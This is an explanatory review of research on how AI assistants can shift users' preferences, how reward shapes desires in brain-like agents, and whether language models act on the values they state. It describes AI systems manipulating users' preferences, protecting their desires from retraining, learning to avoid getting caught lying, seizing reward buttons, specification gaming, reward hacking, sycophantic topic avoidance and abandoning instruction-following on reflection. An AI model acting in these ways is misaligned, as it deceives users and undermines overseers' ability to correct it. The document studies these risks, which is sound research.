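All of this assumes that the person who judges later still wants roughly the same things. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption by making a person's preferences part of the situation that the assistant affects. Let *x*ₜ be the state of the world on evening *t*, θₜ the person's preferences and *a*ₜ what the assistant does. Then the next evening's world and preferences both depend on the assistant:

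(*x*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | *x*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ)

The symbol ~ means that the outcome also depends on chance. In the usual approach θ stays fixed, so one reward function can score the whole history. Here θ can change, so a developer has to decide whose preferences to use to score it.

Suppose the viewer also likes to read in the evening. Today she would score an evening of reading at 5 and an evening of videos at 2. An assistant could leave her to read, or prompt her to watch videos every night for a month. After thirty nights of prompting, she would score videos at 9 and reading at 1. For simplicity, assume that she follows the prompts, that her preferences change all at once at the end of the month, and that we count sixty evenings in total.

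If the assistant leaves her alone, she reads for sixty evenings and her preferences don't change, so every rule gives 60 × 5 = 300. If it prompts her, she watches videos for sixty evenings, and the total depends on who is judging:

| Who judges | Left to read | Prompted to watch | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her first self | 300 | 60 × 2 = 120 | Leave her alone |
| Her last self | 300 | 60 × 9 = 540 | Prompt her |
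| Each self in turn | 300 | 30 × 2 + 30 × 9 = 330 | Prompt her |

A later rating is sincere, but the user gives it after the month is over, when she is rested, knows how the month went, and loves videos. Waiting longer for her judgment makes the problem worse, because the assistant has more time to change her.

Even letting each self judge its own evenings, which sounds fairer, favours the change if the new self lasts long enough. Prompting loses her 3 points an evening for the first thirty evenings and gains her 4 points an evening afterwards, so she has a net gain after another twenty-three. This also assumes that her two selves use the same scale, so that 9 points to one are worth more than 5 points to the other. If we instead give each self's favourite activity a score of 1, reading gives her 60 points and prompting gives her 30 × 0.4 + 30 × 1 = 42, so the assistant should leave her alone.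 Her behaviour doesn't determine which scale is right.

Existing methods already prioritise a person's preferences at a particular time, usually implicitly. According to Kanwal and Tran's summary of Carroll and colleagues, a system that imitates people's past behaviour prioritises their early preferences. One trained through RLHF prioritises their judgment after the interaction, and recommender systems tend to prioritise users' engagement in the moment.

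### Learning to love music

The first self may not always be the right judge, although the example may suggest that it is. Suppose a man spends his evenings watching quiz shows, which he scores at 5, and would score an evening of chamber music at 2. A friend lends him recordings, explains what to listen for and takes him to concerts, and after a month he scores music at 9 and quiz shows at 1. He is delighted, and few people would say that his friend had harmed him.

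His scores are the same as the viewer's, so each rule treats the two people alike. Judging by the first self protects the viewer from the videos but keeps the man from the music. Judging by the last self, or by each in turn, lets the man learn to love music but also lets the assistant change what the viewer wants. Any rule based only on these scores will be wrong about one of the two people, unless we accept that both changes are good or both are bad.

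Carroll and colleagues considered a more cautious rule that allows only policies every possible self would find at least as good as doing nothing, so doing nothing is always allowed. The rule excludes the month of videos because her first self objects to it, but it also excludes the music for the same reason.

Another reply is that people have preferences about what they will come to prefer. If they were told beforehand how they would change, the man might say that he would like to be someone who enjoys music, while the viewer would probably be horrified to learn that she would give up books. An assistant could ask about the change before starting on it. This reply separates the two cases as long as each person has a view about the change in advance. It helps less with a teenager who is sure that classical music is boring and doesn't want to find out otherwise. An assistant could reasonably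 offer him one concert and let him leave at the interval, since a single evening would give him some of the knowledge he lacks without changing him much.

### Governing the change

Kanwal and Tran's proposal, Constructive Alignment, addresses their concern with how preferences change by limiting when an assistant may pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being. The assistant must keep the person's immediate wants, goals and values from diverging too far, and she must be able to endorse the outcome on reflection. The assistant also mustn't shift her preferences too far or too fast, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

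Some of these conditions do no better than the earlier rules. Kanwal and Tran test endorsement by asking the person at the end, so the viewer who has come to love videos would pass. They mention asking over a longer period instead, but that would help only if the period included the time before the change. The condition about conflicting wants has a similar gap. Videos conflict with her wish to be rested for work, but an assistant could remove the conflict by persuading her that work doesn't matter.

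The limit on influence restricts how far the assistant can move a person's preferences from where they would have been under some baseline. If we add up the differences in her scores, the viewer has moved |5 − 1| + |2 − 9| = 11 points from where she would have been if left alone. The man has also moved 11 points, so any limit strict enough to prevent her change would also prevent his. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be with a human tutor. A tutor would have changed the man in much the same way, so he would hardly count as having moved. Comparing him with a tutored student gives the right answer, but only because someone has already decided that his month was education and hers wasn't.

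The conditions on factual beliefs and on options distinguish the cases better. An assistant that told the viewer that sleep was overrated would make her beliefs less accurate, while the man's friend told him true things about music. The man can also still follow a quiz show whenever he likes. If months of short clips have left the viewer unable to concentrate on a novel, as Kanwal and Tran fear they might, she has lost an ability that she can't regain just by changing her mind. But these conditions would still allow an assistant to draw her toward videos if it told her nothing false and didn't harm her concentration.

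Kanwal and Tran present the conditions as one possible set and leave open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits. They accept that comparing people with how they would have been without the assistant can be a mistake, because someone with an addiction may need to be changed. Nobody can yet build an assistant from the proposal and check whether it works.

A developer who wanted to use later ratings could still take precautions. The viewer could write down at the start what she hopes the assistant will do for her, and which changes in herself she would and wouldn't welcome. A month later, she could report how satisfied she was, along with facts such as how she slept and what she read. The developer could show those facts to people who had never used the assistant and ask them to judge the month by what she wrote at the start. If her satisfaction rose while these judges thought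 the assistant was failing her, she might have learned something since the start, as the man did about music. The developer would then have to ask her what she had learned, and check that she hadn't simply got it from the assistant. The developer could also give some users a version that never prompts them, and see whether they come to want different things from the other users.

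## Reward and endorsed desire in an artificial agent built like a human

An assistant that learns from the viewer's ratings doesn't need any desires of its own. But some researchers expect future AI systems to acquire desires from reward, much as people seem to. Such an agent might have urges and second thoughts like the viewer's, and might object if its makers tried to change it. Nobody has built one, so the arguments about it rely on brain science, introspection and experience with simpler programs.

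### How reward edits desires

Steven Byrnes's brain-like agent has a reward function, a world model that predicts what will happen, and learned desires that make some of the predicted plans more attractive than others. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes separates learning about the world from learning what to want. Learning that the capital of Uganda is Kampala changes your world model but not your desires. But if you try a new activity and find it very pleasant, you will want to do it again.

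Suppose a company builds the viewer a bedtime assistant of this kind, which controls the lights and speakers in her flat. A sensor under her mattress gives it 10 points of reward whenever it detects a person's weight on the bed at eleven. One night the assistant happens to dim the lights, she goes to bed, and the points arrive. Byrnes's "little demon", the editor of the assistant's desires, doesn't know what a bed is. It just makes whatever the assistant had in mind, such as the viewer lying down, more attractive. A simple rule of this kind is:

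New desire = old desire + α × (reward − old desire)

Here α is the learning rate. If α is 0.2, the assistant's desire to see her in bed rises from 0 to 2 after the first night, to 3.6 after the second, and eventually to nearly 10. The editor makes no further corrections once the desire matches the reward.

The assistant chooses each plan by its present desires, and the reward comes only afterwards. It can't use the reward function to score a plan it hasn't tried. At ten in the evening, it acts on the thought of her being in bed, and the coming reward affects its choice only if it has learned to want reward too. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains that the agent and its editor together form a system that maximises reward, but the agent alone only pursues its desires.

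### When an agent would seek its own reward

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in 2022 about programs that have no separate store of desires. In these programs, reward directly strengthens whatever computation led to it. Turner imagines someone training a program to put away rubbish by pressing a button each time it succeeds. At those moments the program is processing information about rubbish and bins, so the button strengthens its tendency to put rubbish away. If the program later works out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it, because doing so would train it to pursue button presses instead of putting rubbish away.

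Turner argues that selecting programs that collect a lot of reward need not produce programs that aim at reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive success but people mostly don't aim at that. Some learning programs have been proven to end up maximising reward, but the proofs assume that the program explores thoroughly. If they applied to people, a person would cross the world for a drug she had never tried, provided it was rewarding enough.

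Turner qualified his argument in 2025, acknowledging that language models are trained on a great deal of text before their reward training starts. They may therefore already think about earning reward when that training begins, and it could strengthen those thoughts.

Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive for reward, which makes an agent prefer more reward when other things are equal, from a strong drive, which makes it care about nothing else. He thinks nearly everyone has something like the weak drive and hardly anyone has the strong one. What an artificial agent learns first may determine which drive it develops. Suppose the editor adds up the appeal of everything the assistant has in mind and compares the total with the reward. If the thought of the viewer being in bed already has a value of 10 when the assistant discovers the reward signal in its own circuits, the total already matches the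 reward, and the thought of the signal stays at 0. If the assistant had known about the signal from the first night, each thought would have ended up at about 5. Psychologists call the first effect blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone added later.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. An assistant that valued the reward signal at 0 would always choose the viewer's sleep, while one that valued both at 5 would be torn between the two.

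What the agent can see also matters. In his earlier essay, Byrnes thought a robot might or might not want to seize a remote control that delivered its rewards. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he expects a robot that sees someone press the reward button to start wanting the button pressed, and eventually to grab it. This is compatible with Turner's argument that reward-seeking is unlikely unless there is a specific reason for training to strengthen thoughts about reward, because a button in plain view is such a reason.

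### Imagined approval

So far the assistant has desires but no opinion of them, whereas the viewer wishes she didn't want the next clip. Byrnes traces that wish to a reward for approval. People find it rewarding when someone they like or admire thinks well of them, and mildly rewarding just to imagine it, which he believes they do thousands of times a day. The imagined audience can see into the viewer's mind, so she can feel proud or ashamed of what she wants as well as what she does. On this account, her endorsed desires are mostly the ones her friends and heroes would admire if they could see them, while rewards for things like food and novelty mostly produce urges.

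Pride comes immediately. Byrnes gives the example of someone saving for a car, who seems to be giving something up now for a benefit in three months but is already enjoying the thought of being sensible. The viewer's present bias therefore doesn't shrink her pride as it shrinks tomorrow's tiredness. With a β of 0.5, she gains only 1 unit at eleven from another hour of videos. If the pride of going to bed is worth 2 units to her right then, she goes to bed. This could explain how people sometimes resist a temptation in full view without a lock.

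It might also explain why people usually plan against their urges and seldom against their endorsed desires. Byrnes compares a person who is hungry and sleepy with a hunger striker who wants both food and freedom. Neither hunger nor sleepiness has an advantage over the other. The wish for freedom has an advantage over hunger because planning against a desire means thinking about yourself, which tends to make people imagine how they look to others. The viewer locks her phone away to protect her sleep, but she would feel silly hiding her alarm clock to protect her viewing.

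Endorsement can grow out of a person's own desires as well as out of conformity. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes Bob, who might become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs. Bob might instead start by loving wine, then come to admire other people who love it and feel proud of being like them.

A reader of Byrnes's essay on approval claimed to have deliberately replaced their imagined audience with a fictional type of person. The reader said they then began to take pride in selfish acts, which they had almost never done before. A single anonymous report is weak evidence, but the theory predicts that changing the audience would change what a person endorses.

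### An agent that disowns nothing

Byrnes argues that without a reward for imagined approval, an agent would judge its desires only by their results. The main result of wanting something is that you are more likely to get it. So if the assistant wanted the viewer to go to bed, it would also be glad that it wanted this, and it would approve of its other desires for the same reason.

Its desires could still conflict. Suppose it also likes to play quiet music and has ten hours a week, of which it spends *x* on getting her to bed and *y* on music. If it values the result at log *x* + log *y*, it will spend five hours on each. It could end the conflict by deleting its love of music and spending no time on it. But it would judge that plan by its present desires, and log *y* falls without limit as *y* approaches zero. Byrnes tentatively expects such an agent to keep dividing its time.

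If he is right, this agent may have no considered preferences that conflict with its momentary ones in the way that the viewer's wish to sleep conflicts with the pull of the next clip. In that case, it would approve of all its desires, and nobody could use its approval to choose which ones to steer it toward.

This conjecture probably doesn't cover every kind of second thought. A sophisticated planner can see why a lock is useful without having an audience, so an agent without pride could see it too. That agent could also drop a desire that depended on a false belief. But it would have no reason to disown a desire just for being the wrong kind to have, as the viewer might if she thought her scrolling was childish.

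Byrnes's evidence comes largely from his own theory of the brain and from everyday experience. Studying people who care little about approval would test his account. Byrnes thinks sociopaths have a very weak approval reward. When a reader asked what they want on reflection, he said he didn't know, but in May 2026 he added that their case fits his model after all. If many sociopaths struggle against a craving and wish they didn't have it, even when it harms nothing they care about, then endorsed desires must have a source other than approval reward.

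### Other sources of endorsement

One rival explanation is that the viewer sides with sleep because she sees further ahead when she reflects, much as Peysakhovich's system 2 overrides the impulse to eat a donut. This explanation is simpler than Byrnes's and fits her case well. It accounts less well for why people are ashamed of some desires that do them no harm, or why someone who is both hungry and sleepy disowns neither feeling.

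A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives more credit to culture and argument, saying that people learn moral ideas as facts about the world, extend them by reasoning, and with enough exposure come to feel them. The commenter points out that almost nobody objected to slavery before the eighteenth century, though many people saw slaves suffer every day. Innate sympathy was evidently not enough to make them object. If this account is right, an artificial agent that learned from human books might acquire endorsed desires even if nobody programmed it to enjoy approval.

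Byrnes would ask why the agent should care about what it reads. In his view, a learning program whose reward was always zero would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. That shows that an agent needs some reward, but not that it needs approval. Curiosity might lead an agent to read moral philosophy, but it could understand the arguments perfectly and still not care about them.

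Watson's account of endorsement differs from Byrnes's. For Watson, a person can value something even if everyone she admires would laugh at it. Byrnes could reply that the person is then imagining a different audience, such as a dead grandmother or a saint. But if any imagined audience counts, Byrnes's theory becomes hard to test.

### Shaping desires too much or too little

However an agent gets its desires, its makers have to decide how long reward should keep changing them. Suppose the assistant has learned to want the viewer in bed. One night, while packing for a trip, the viewer leaves a heavy suitcase on the mattress at eleven. The sensor sends 10 points, and the editor makes the thought of a suitcase on the bed a little more attractive. After enough such accidents, the assistant will want weight on the mattress, whether or not the weight is the viewer's. Researchers call this specification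 gaming, which means earning reward in a way the designer didn't intend. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that kidnaps people's families to make those people give it good ratings.

Switching off the editor after a month, before the assistant learned about suitcases, would help only if the assistant learned the right desire first. Byrnes doubts that it usually would. He compares wanting not to mislead people with wanting not to get caught misleading them. Getting caught immediately annoys people, so an agent would probably first learn to avoid getting caught, and stopping early would preserve that desire.

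Stopping would also freeze whatever else the assistant happened to learn that month. If she had been ill and slept with the lights on, it might want the lights on permanently. Byrnes considers this a minor problem and is more worried about new situations. Suppose the viewer takes a job with night shifts, or spends a night on a sleeper train. A person who wanted her to rest would think about the new situation and notice their own feelings about it. An assistant that can no longer learn from reward has no comparable way to decide. Byrnes suggests it might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its old concept of bedtime with a better one that it doesn't care about.

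Giving the agent a broader goal, such as human flourishing, doesn't remove the difficulty. We judge whether a strange future would count as flourishing largely by whether it seems good to us. This makes the concept appear to cover new cases easily, but a machine without human reactions would have only the concept to judge by.

People get around the dilemma in part by updating some reactions only in certain situations. Byrnes proposes that people's compassionate reactions update when the other person is physically present and stop updating when that person is absent. This may be why most people don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends, although cheating them would often be to their advantage. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes corrected the lesson he had drawn from this. He now thinks that stopping updates by itself produces things like phobias, where the mere thought of a spider causes fear that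 may persist even after thousands of encounters with harmless spiders. Kindness depends on a reward that responds to what someone believes about another person's feelings, so people can feel bad about hurting a friend who will never find out.

### Avoiding an experience to keep a desire

An agent might also prevent reward from editing its desires. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. Cigarettes might well give him enough reward to create a craving, but they can't if he never tries one. *Reward Function Design* points out that some people go further and change the reward itself. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and a person addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the opioids' effect.

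In a person, this is a considered preference winning against a reward, but the same behaviour in an artificial agent could be a disaster for its designer. Suppose the company decides that the viewer's late Thursdays with her friends are good for her, and changes the reward function to give the assistant 15 points for each one. The assistant still wants her in bed at eleven. If it understands that one late Thursday would start to change what it wants, it may dim the lights even earlier on Thursdays. The assistant would then never get the new reward, so changing the reward function would have no effect.

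Byrnes expects an agent to protect its desires like this by default, particularly if they concern the distant future. He imagines a man in the middle of a long campaign to prevent nuclear war. Someone offers him a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. The man refuses because he would stop campaigning if he took it. An agent protects its present desires, which needn't include its reward function. For example, an agent that wanted only reward would protect that desire while rewriting its reward function to give it an infinite score.

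People protect only some of their desires from change. Byrnes wouldn't mind if he came to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. People also welcome some changes in themselves, which they see as growing older and wiser. Byrnes's theory accounts for this, because if a person's friends and heroes admire people who can change their minds, she will want to be able to change hers.

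### The two dilemmas of 2026

In notes from 2026, Byrnes divides the problem into two dilemmas. One concerns an agent's gut reactions, which it learns from examples labelled good or bad, or honest or dishonest. The other concerns what the agent values over the long run.

| | If it can keep changing | If its makers stop the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Gut reactions** | New technology creates situations in which the labels no longer match what the makers meant | The agent's understanding changes, so its old reactions no longer mean what they did |
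| **Values, such as "torture is bad"** | Nobody can predict what it will eventually want | It can't improve morally, and its fixed values may break down in a very different world |

Byrnes finds all four outcomes unacceptable, and admits that he has repeatedly rejected a plan for one reason and its replacement for the opposite reason. He now leans toward letting the agent's values change. He points out that people already live with both dilemmas without anyone holding their values fixed. A capable agent could also use foresight to preserve the values it cared about most. He would start by having the agent study problems and advise people, so that it could do some of its thinking before new technology transformed the world. This wouldn't prevent every shock, since philosophical reflection alone can overturn an agent's concepts.

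This answer depends on the agent having good values to preserve. Byrnes hopes to instill such values with rewards modelled on human sympathy and approval, but he is unsure the values would last. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, but a vastly more powerful agent could be certain that nobody would catch it. But he also worries about lying when the other person wouldn't much mind, and he is hardly bothered by annoying people when he is confident that he is right. That looks more like pride in being honest than fear of getting caught. He concludes that motives of this kind can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if designers set them up correctly.

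### Whether a safe agent must resemble a person

Byrnes starts from human drives because they sometimes produce decent behaviour. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote his essay, argues that safe motives may not need to be very human-like. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that current methods will produce AIs whose strange drives will lead to catastrophe.

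Carlsmith accepts that the drives may be strange. He also accepts that an AI free to remake the world would need values that were almost exactly right, because pursuing even slightly wrong values to the limit could leave little that people care about. But he doesn't want anyone to build that sort of AI. He wants one that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power or escape correction, a trait that researchers call corrigibility. Such an AI needs motives about its own actions, such as a kind of honesty that stops it from telling a lie now even to prevent itself from telling five later.

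To show that an AI can be safe even if these motives are imperfect, Carlsmith imagines one that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout its training but differs in some other cases. That AI could still be safe if the two concepts also agreed in the dangerous situations it met. Similarly, we trust honest people even when they disagree about bizarre hypothetical lies, and a program can recognise cats reliably without sharing the human concept of a cat. The difference would matter more if the program had to create the most cat-like image possible, because it would then search for extreme cases.

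Byrnes's example of an agent that learns not to get caught lying is a dangerous version of schmonesty. It matches honesty whenever someone is checking and differs whenever the agent can lie safely. So small differences between an AI's concepts and ours may be harmless, but only if they don't arise in situations where the AI has most to gain. Carlsmith recognises that strange motives make behaviour harder to predict. He also sets aside the possibility that an AI behaves well in training to mislead its makers, which would need a separate solution.

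Even an AI with human-like motives might look for harmful plans that its rules happened to allow if it wanted some distant result badly enough. If its makers gave the rules more weight, it might become too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith also worries that advanced minds may naturally resist a life of taking orders, and he thinks that relying on strange minds more intelligent than people would be extremely dangerous.

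Carlsmith and Byrnes are partly talking about different systems. Carlsmith is encouraged by current AIs, which learn human concepts from text early in training and often behave well in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes's agent would learn its desires mainly from reward, so the good behaviour of language models is weaker evidence about how it would behave.

### Whose considered preferences?

The company would build the bedtime assistant to serve the viewer. If the assistant also has considered preferences of its own, steering an agent toward considered preferences could mean steering it toward the viewer's, the company's or its own. The viewer might want to keep her Thursdays, the company might want her to renew her subscription, and the assistant might take pride in a perfect record of early nights.

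An assistant that was faithful to its own considered preferences would have a reason to resist both the viewer and the company. It could protect its pride in early nights from a new reward function, just as the viewer protects her sleep from her phone. We admire her for that because she is controlling her own life, whereas the assistant would be controlling hers.

A reward for approval might make the assistant more willing to accept correction, since it could take pride in deferring to the viewer. But Byrnes doubts that a wish to please would be enough. In his notes, he expects an agent that wants people's immediate approval to flatter them, and one that wants their eventual approval to brainwash them. He would rather build a disagreeable nerd that takes pride in finding the truth and sharing it. At eleven, it would tell the viewer that she has regretted most of her late nights but hardly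 any of her Thursdays, even if she didn't want to hear it. He thinks people might well ignore such an agent, and that if it cared too much about the future, it might stop advising them and act on its own.

Carlsmith would give the assistant a constant desire to follow instructions, even when it knows an instruction will lead to its own shutdown. The assistant would then let the company correct it, even if it disagreed. The viewer would also need some control over the instructions, because a company that can correct the assistant's view of her Thursdays can also tell it to keep her watching.

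## Do language models act on the values they state?

The viewer could ask a language model for help tonight, although nobody has built the bedtime assistant of Byrnes's theory. Suppose she asks whether it puts a user's long-term interests above what the user wants right now, and it answers that it does. At eleven she asks for another series to watch, and it lists five. It may have a value that it fails to act on, or it may have no settled view about bedtimes and answer each question according to how it is worded.

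### General questions and concrete choices

Researchers usually measure a model's stated preferences with abstract questions, such as whether honesty matters more than kindness. After enough comparisons, they can rank the values by how often the model picks each one. To measure revealed preferences, they describe a concrete situation, have the model choose an action, and work out which value the action serves.

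A model's considered preference would have to hold up when the model sees both its stated value and its choice in a scenario, and when the question is reworded. Neither answer automatically meets that standard. A model can endorse honesty in general without weighing any case in which honesty hurts someone. Its choice in a scenario is closer to conduct, but may depend on a detail that the model would dismiss as irrelevant if someone pointed it out.

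Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions about topics such as risk, fairness and moral dilemmas, with several scenarios for each. They asked each question in ten wordings and compared how often a model endorsed a principle with how often it followed that principle in the scenarios. A model that endorsed a principle in nine of the ten wordings but followed it in half of the scenarios would have a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and on single questions it ranged from 0 to 1. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions.

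Some of these deviations aren't really contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It would have a car swerve into one person to spare five pedestrians, but not into two people. Someone could accept one death and refuse two without contradicting herself, though Gu and colleagues treat this as a switch from counting lives to refusing to harm. Asked whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner, GPT-4.1 said yes. Playing a man called Peter, it chose the better-looking of two women, but playing a woman called Kate, it chose the richer of two men. Kate's choice doesn't contradict the answer, because the question was about people in general.

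The model's explanation of Kate's choice is more worrying. It cited compatibility and never mentioned that Kate was a woman, although the scenarios differed only in the sex of the people involved. If a model can leave out the cause when explaining its own choice, the viewer won't learn much by asking her assistant why it recommended five series.

### Letting a model say that it depends

A forced choice between two values also hides indifference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much this matters, using 24 models and 16 values drawn from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They ranked each model's values once from abstract comparisons and once from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

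ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of values and *d* is the difference between a value's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, reversed ones give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Two rankings of 16 values that are identical except that the first and last values are swapped give only 0.34.

In some conditions, models could also answer that they had no preference or that it depended. The researchers dropped these neutral answers and built the rankings from the rest.

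| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely, at about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher, at about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The same model can therefore look inconsistent or fairly consistent, depending on which answers it is allowed to give. The rise to 0.7 makes sense if many forced answers are random, but it describes only the comparisons on which the model gave a firm answer. Depending on the model, between 48% and 100% of the answers to abstract comparisons were neutral. The sharp drop in the bottom row is weak evidence that models act against their values, because many of them gave so few firm answers to the dilemmas that there was little to rank.

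"It depends" can also be the considered answer. If asked to rank friendship against sleep, the viewer might reasonably say that it depends on whether she has work the next morning.

### Steering a model by its own values

Reminding models of the values they had stated did not reliably make them act on those values. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of the 16 values into its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and gave it the dilemmas again. A few small models, including Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, acted somewhat more in line with their rankings. Many others acted less in line with them, and the Claude models did so consistently.

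Shorter lists of values seem to work better. According to Mahajan and colleagues, Andy Liu and co-authors found in 2025 that system prompts improved alignment by about 23% with three values (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness), but by only about 4% with six values based on OpenAI's published specification. A longer list gives a model far more to apply, since three values form 3 pairs that can conflict, six form 15, and sixteen form 120. But the two studies differed in more than list length, so length may not fully explain the results.

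The researchers also built the 16-value ranking from the condition that allowed neutral answers, but presented it to the model as a strict order. A model that had said "it depends" about most pairs was then told to put one value above the other every time. A ranking also leaves out how much more one value matters than another, so it can't settle a dilemma in which the top value is slightly at risk and the next two are badly at risk. The models may have failed to follow the list because it described their values poorly, so their failure doesn't show that they can't follow their values.

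### Separating beliefs from preferences

A model can make a bad choice because it has the wrong priorities or because it is wrong about the facts. An assistant that lets the viewer stay up may give too little weight to her sleep, or may underestimate the chance that one more episode will tire her. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) separates these two explanations by asking a model for a probability as well as a decision.

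They used medical diagnosis. A model reads a patient's details, states the probability *p* that the patient has a disease, and separately chooses whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. If a false alarm costs *F*, a missed disease costs *M* and deferring costs *D*, the expected costs are:

- (1 − *p*) × *F* for diagnosing the disease
- *p* × *M* for ruling it out
- *D* for deferring

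Suppose a false alarm (*F*) has a loss of 1, a missed disease (*M*) a loss of 4 and deferring (*D*) a loss of 0.5. At a probability of 30%, the expected loss is 0.7 for diagnosing, 1.2 for ruling out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. If it keeps ruling the disease out at 30%, it must treat a missed disease as less than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues estimated these ratios from many cases, using the kind of formula that allows for occasional slips in human choices. The estimates changed little when they added random errors to the probabilities.

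They also asked the models what costs they were using. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's own probabilities, gave the decision the model made.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high thinking | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% |

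The inferred costs had an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit these decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some tasks, which made those decisions easy to predict. Even so, a model's own account of its preferences is poor evidence of them when it fits only a quarter of its decisions.

Yamin and colleagues then told the models which costs to use. The inferred ratios usually moved toward the target, but some fell short, some overshot and some moved in the wrong direction. Predictions of how much the instruction would help had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual benefit when they assumed the model had adopted the target exactly, and 0.91 when they used the costs implied by its new decisions. So the models went wrong mostly by adopting the requested preferences imperfectly, and less by acting erratically on the preferences they had adopted.

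Giving a model a better probability appeared to change more than its beliefs. If only the beliefs had changed, the model's old costs should have predicted how much the correction helped, but the correlation was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when the researchers allowed the costs to change too. Given an explicit probability, the models behaved as if deferring had become more costly. By analogy, telling the viewer's assistant how likely she is to be tired tomorrow might also change how readily it gives firm advice.

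### Choices that have consequences

The patients in these tests and the car in Gu and colleagues' scenario were hypothetical, so the models' answers affected no one. Wang and colleagues argue that Gu's scenarios therefore don't reveal preferences. In their own study, a model had to start on whichever task it chose.

A model's choices between questions can be compared with the values its developers describe. Other things being equal, the models favoured questions they could answer very helpfully. But all twenty avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, which is a subtle form of sycophancy. The average effect implies that a model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would pick the one with the unwelcome answer only about 14% of the time. A model could therefore profess honesty and never lie, yet still avoid the conversations in which honesty matters most. Outside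 studies of preference, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models had pursued high test scores in ways the tests' designers evidently did not intend.

A model that chooses consistently between outcomes may not be motivated to bring them about, though. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose repeatedly between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The resulting rankings predicted 94% of further choices on average. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Other language models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake.

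If the models cared about the outcomes, they should have written better entries when the prize was one they ranked highly. Those entries won 51.2% of comparisons with the same models' entries for a low-ranked prize, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to write better, since entries written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons with entries written for the same request without the appeal. The prize could also affect their writing. When it was something generally harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no named prize.

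A person might also rank two charities clearly and write the same essay for either, so this doesn't show that the rankings are meaningless. Zhou and Ackerman describe a related study by Slama and co-authors, in which models' preferences affected their donation advice and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A developer who knows a model's preferences may therefore be able to predict its recommendations but not use those preferences to improve its performance.

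### When an agent reconsiders its aims

Reflection might move an artificial agent's conduct away from good values, the opposite of what people usually hope it will do. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes how an agent that behaves well could lose its aims by thinking about them.

A plan can be pictured as a stack of goals. From the top down, an assistant's stack might be "do what the viewer asks", "get her to bed by eleven" and "dim the lights". If dimming the lights doesn't work, a capable assistant steps back one level and tries something else, such as a reminder. The best time to step back from any level is when reconsidering it, with everything the agent now knows, would change what it does next. An agent wastes time working out the same plan again if it steps back too early, or following a plan it will abandon if it steps back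 too late.

But this rule applies to every level of the stack, including the top. Suppose the assistant follows the viewer's instructions only because it has never asked itself whether to. If it would reject that aim on examination, applying the rule means examining the aim, and it stops following her instructions. This requires an agent that is good at examining its own aims and has one it would reject. Training for long projects may improve that skill, so an agent could behave well for years and then change as it became more capable. The constant desire to follow instructions that Carlsmith describes would have to survive this examination.

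Lucassen and colleagues tested the two ingredients on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which are now mainly of historical interest. They had each model start solving quadratic equations by factoring, then interrupted it to ask whether it should change method. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes shortly before it switched, while GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. The researchers say they chose equations that don't factor neatly, but two of their printed examples do, so some of the switches may have been unnecessary. The results also varied considerably with the wording of the question, which the researchers chose arbitrarily.

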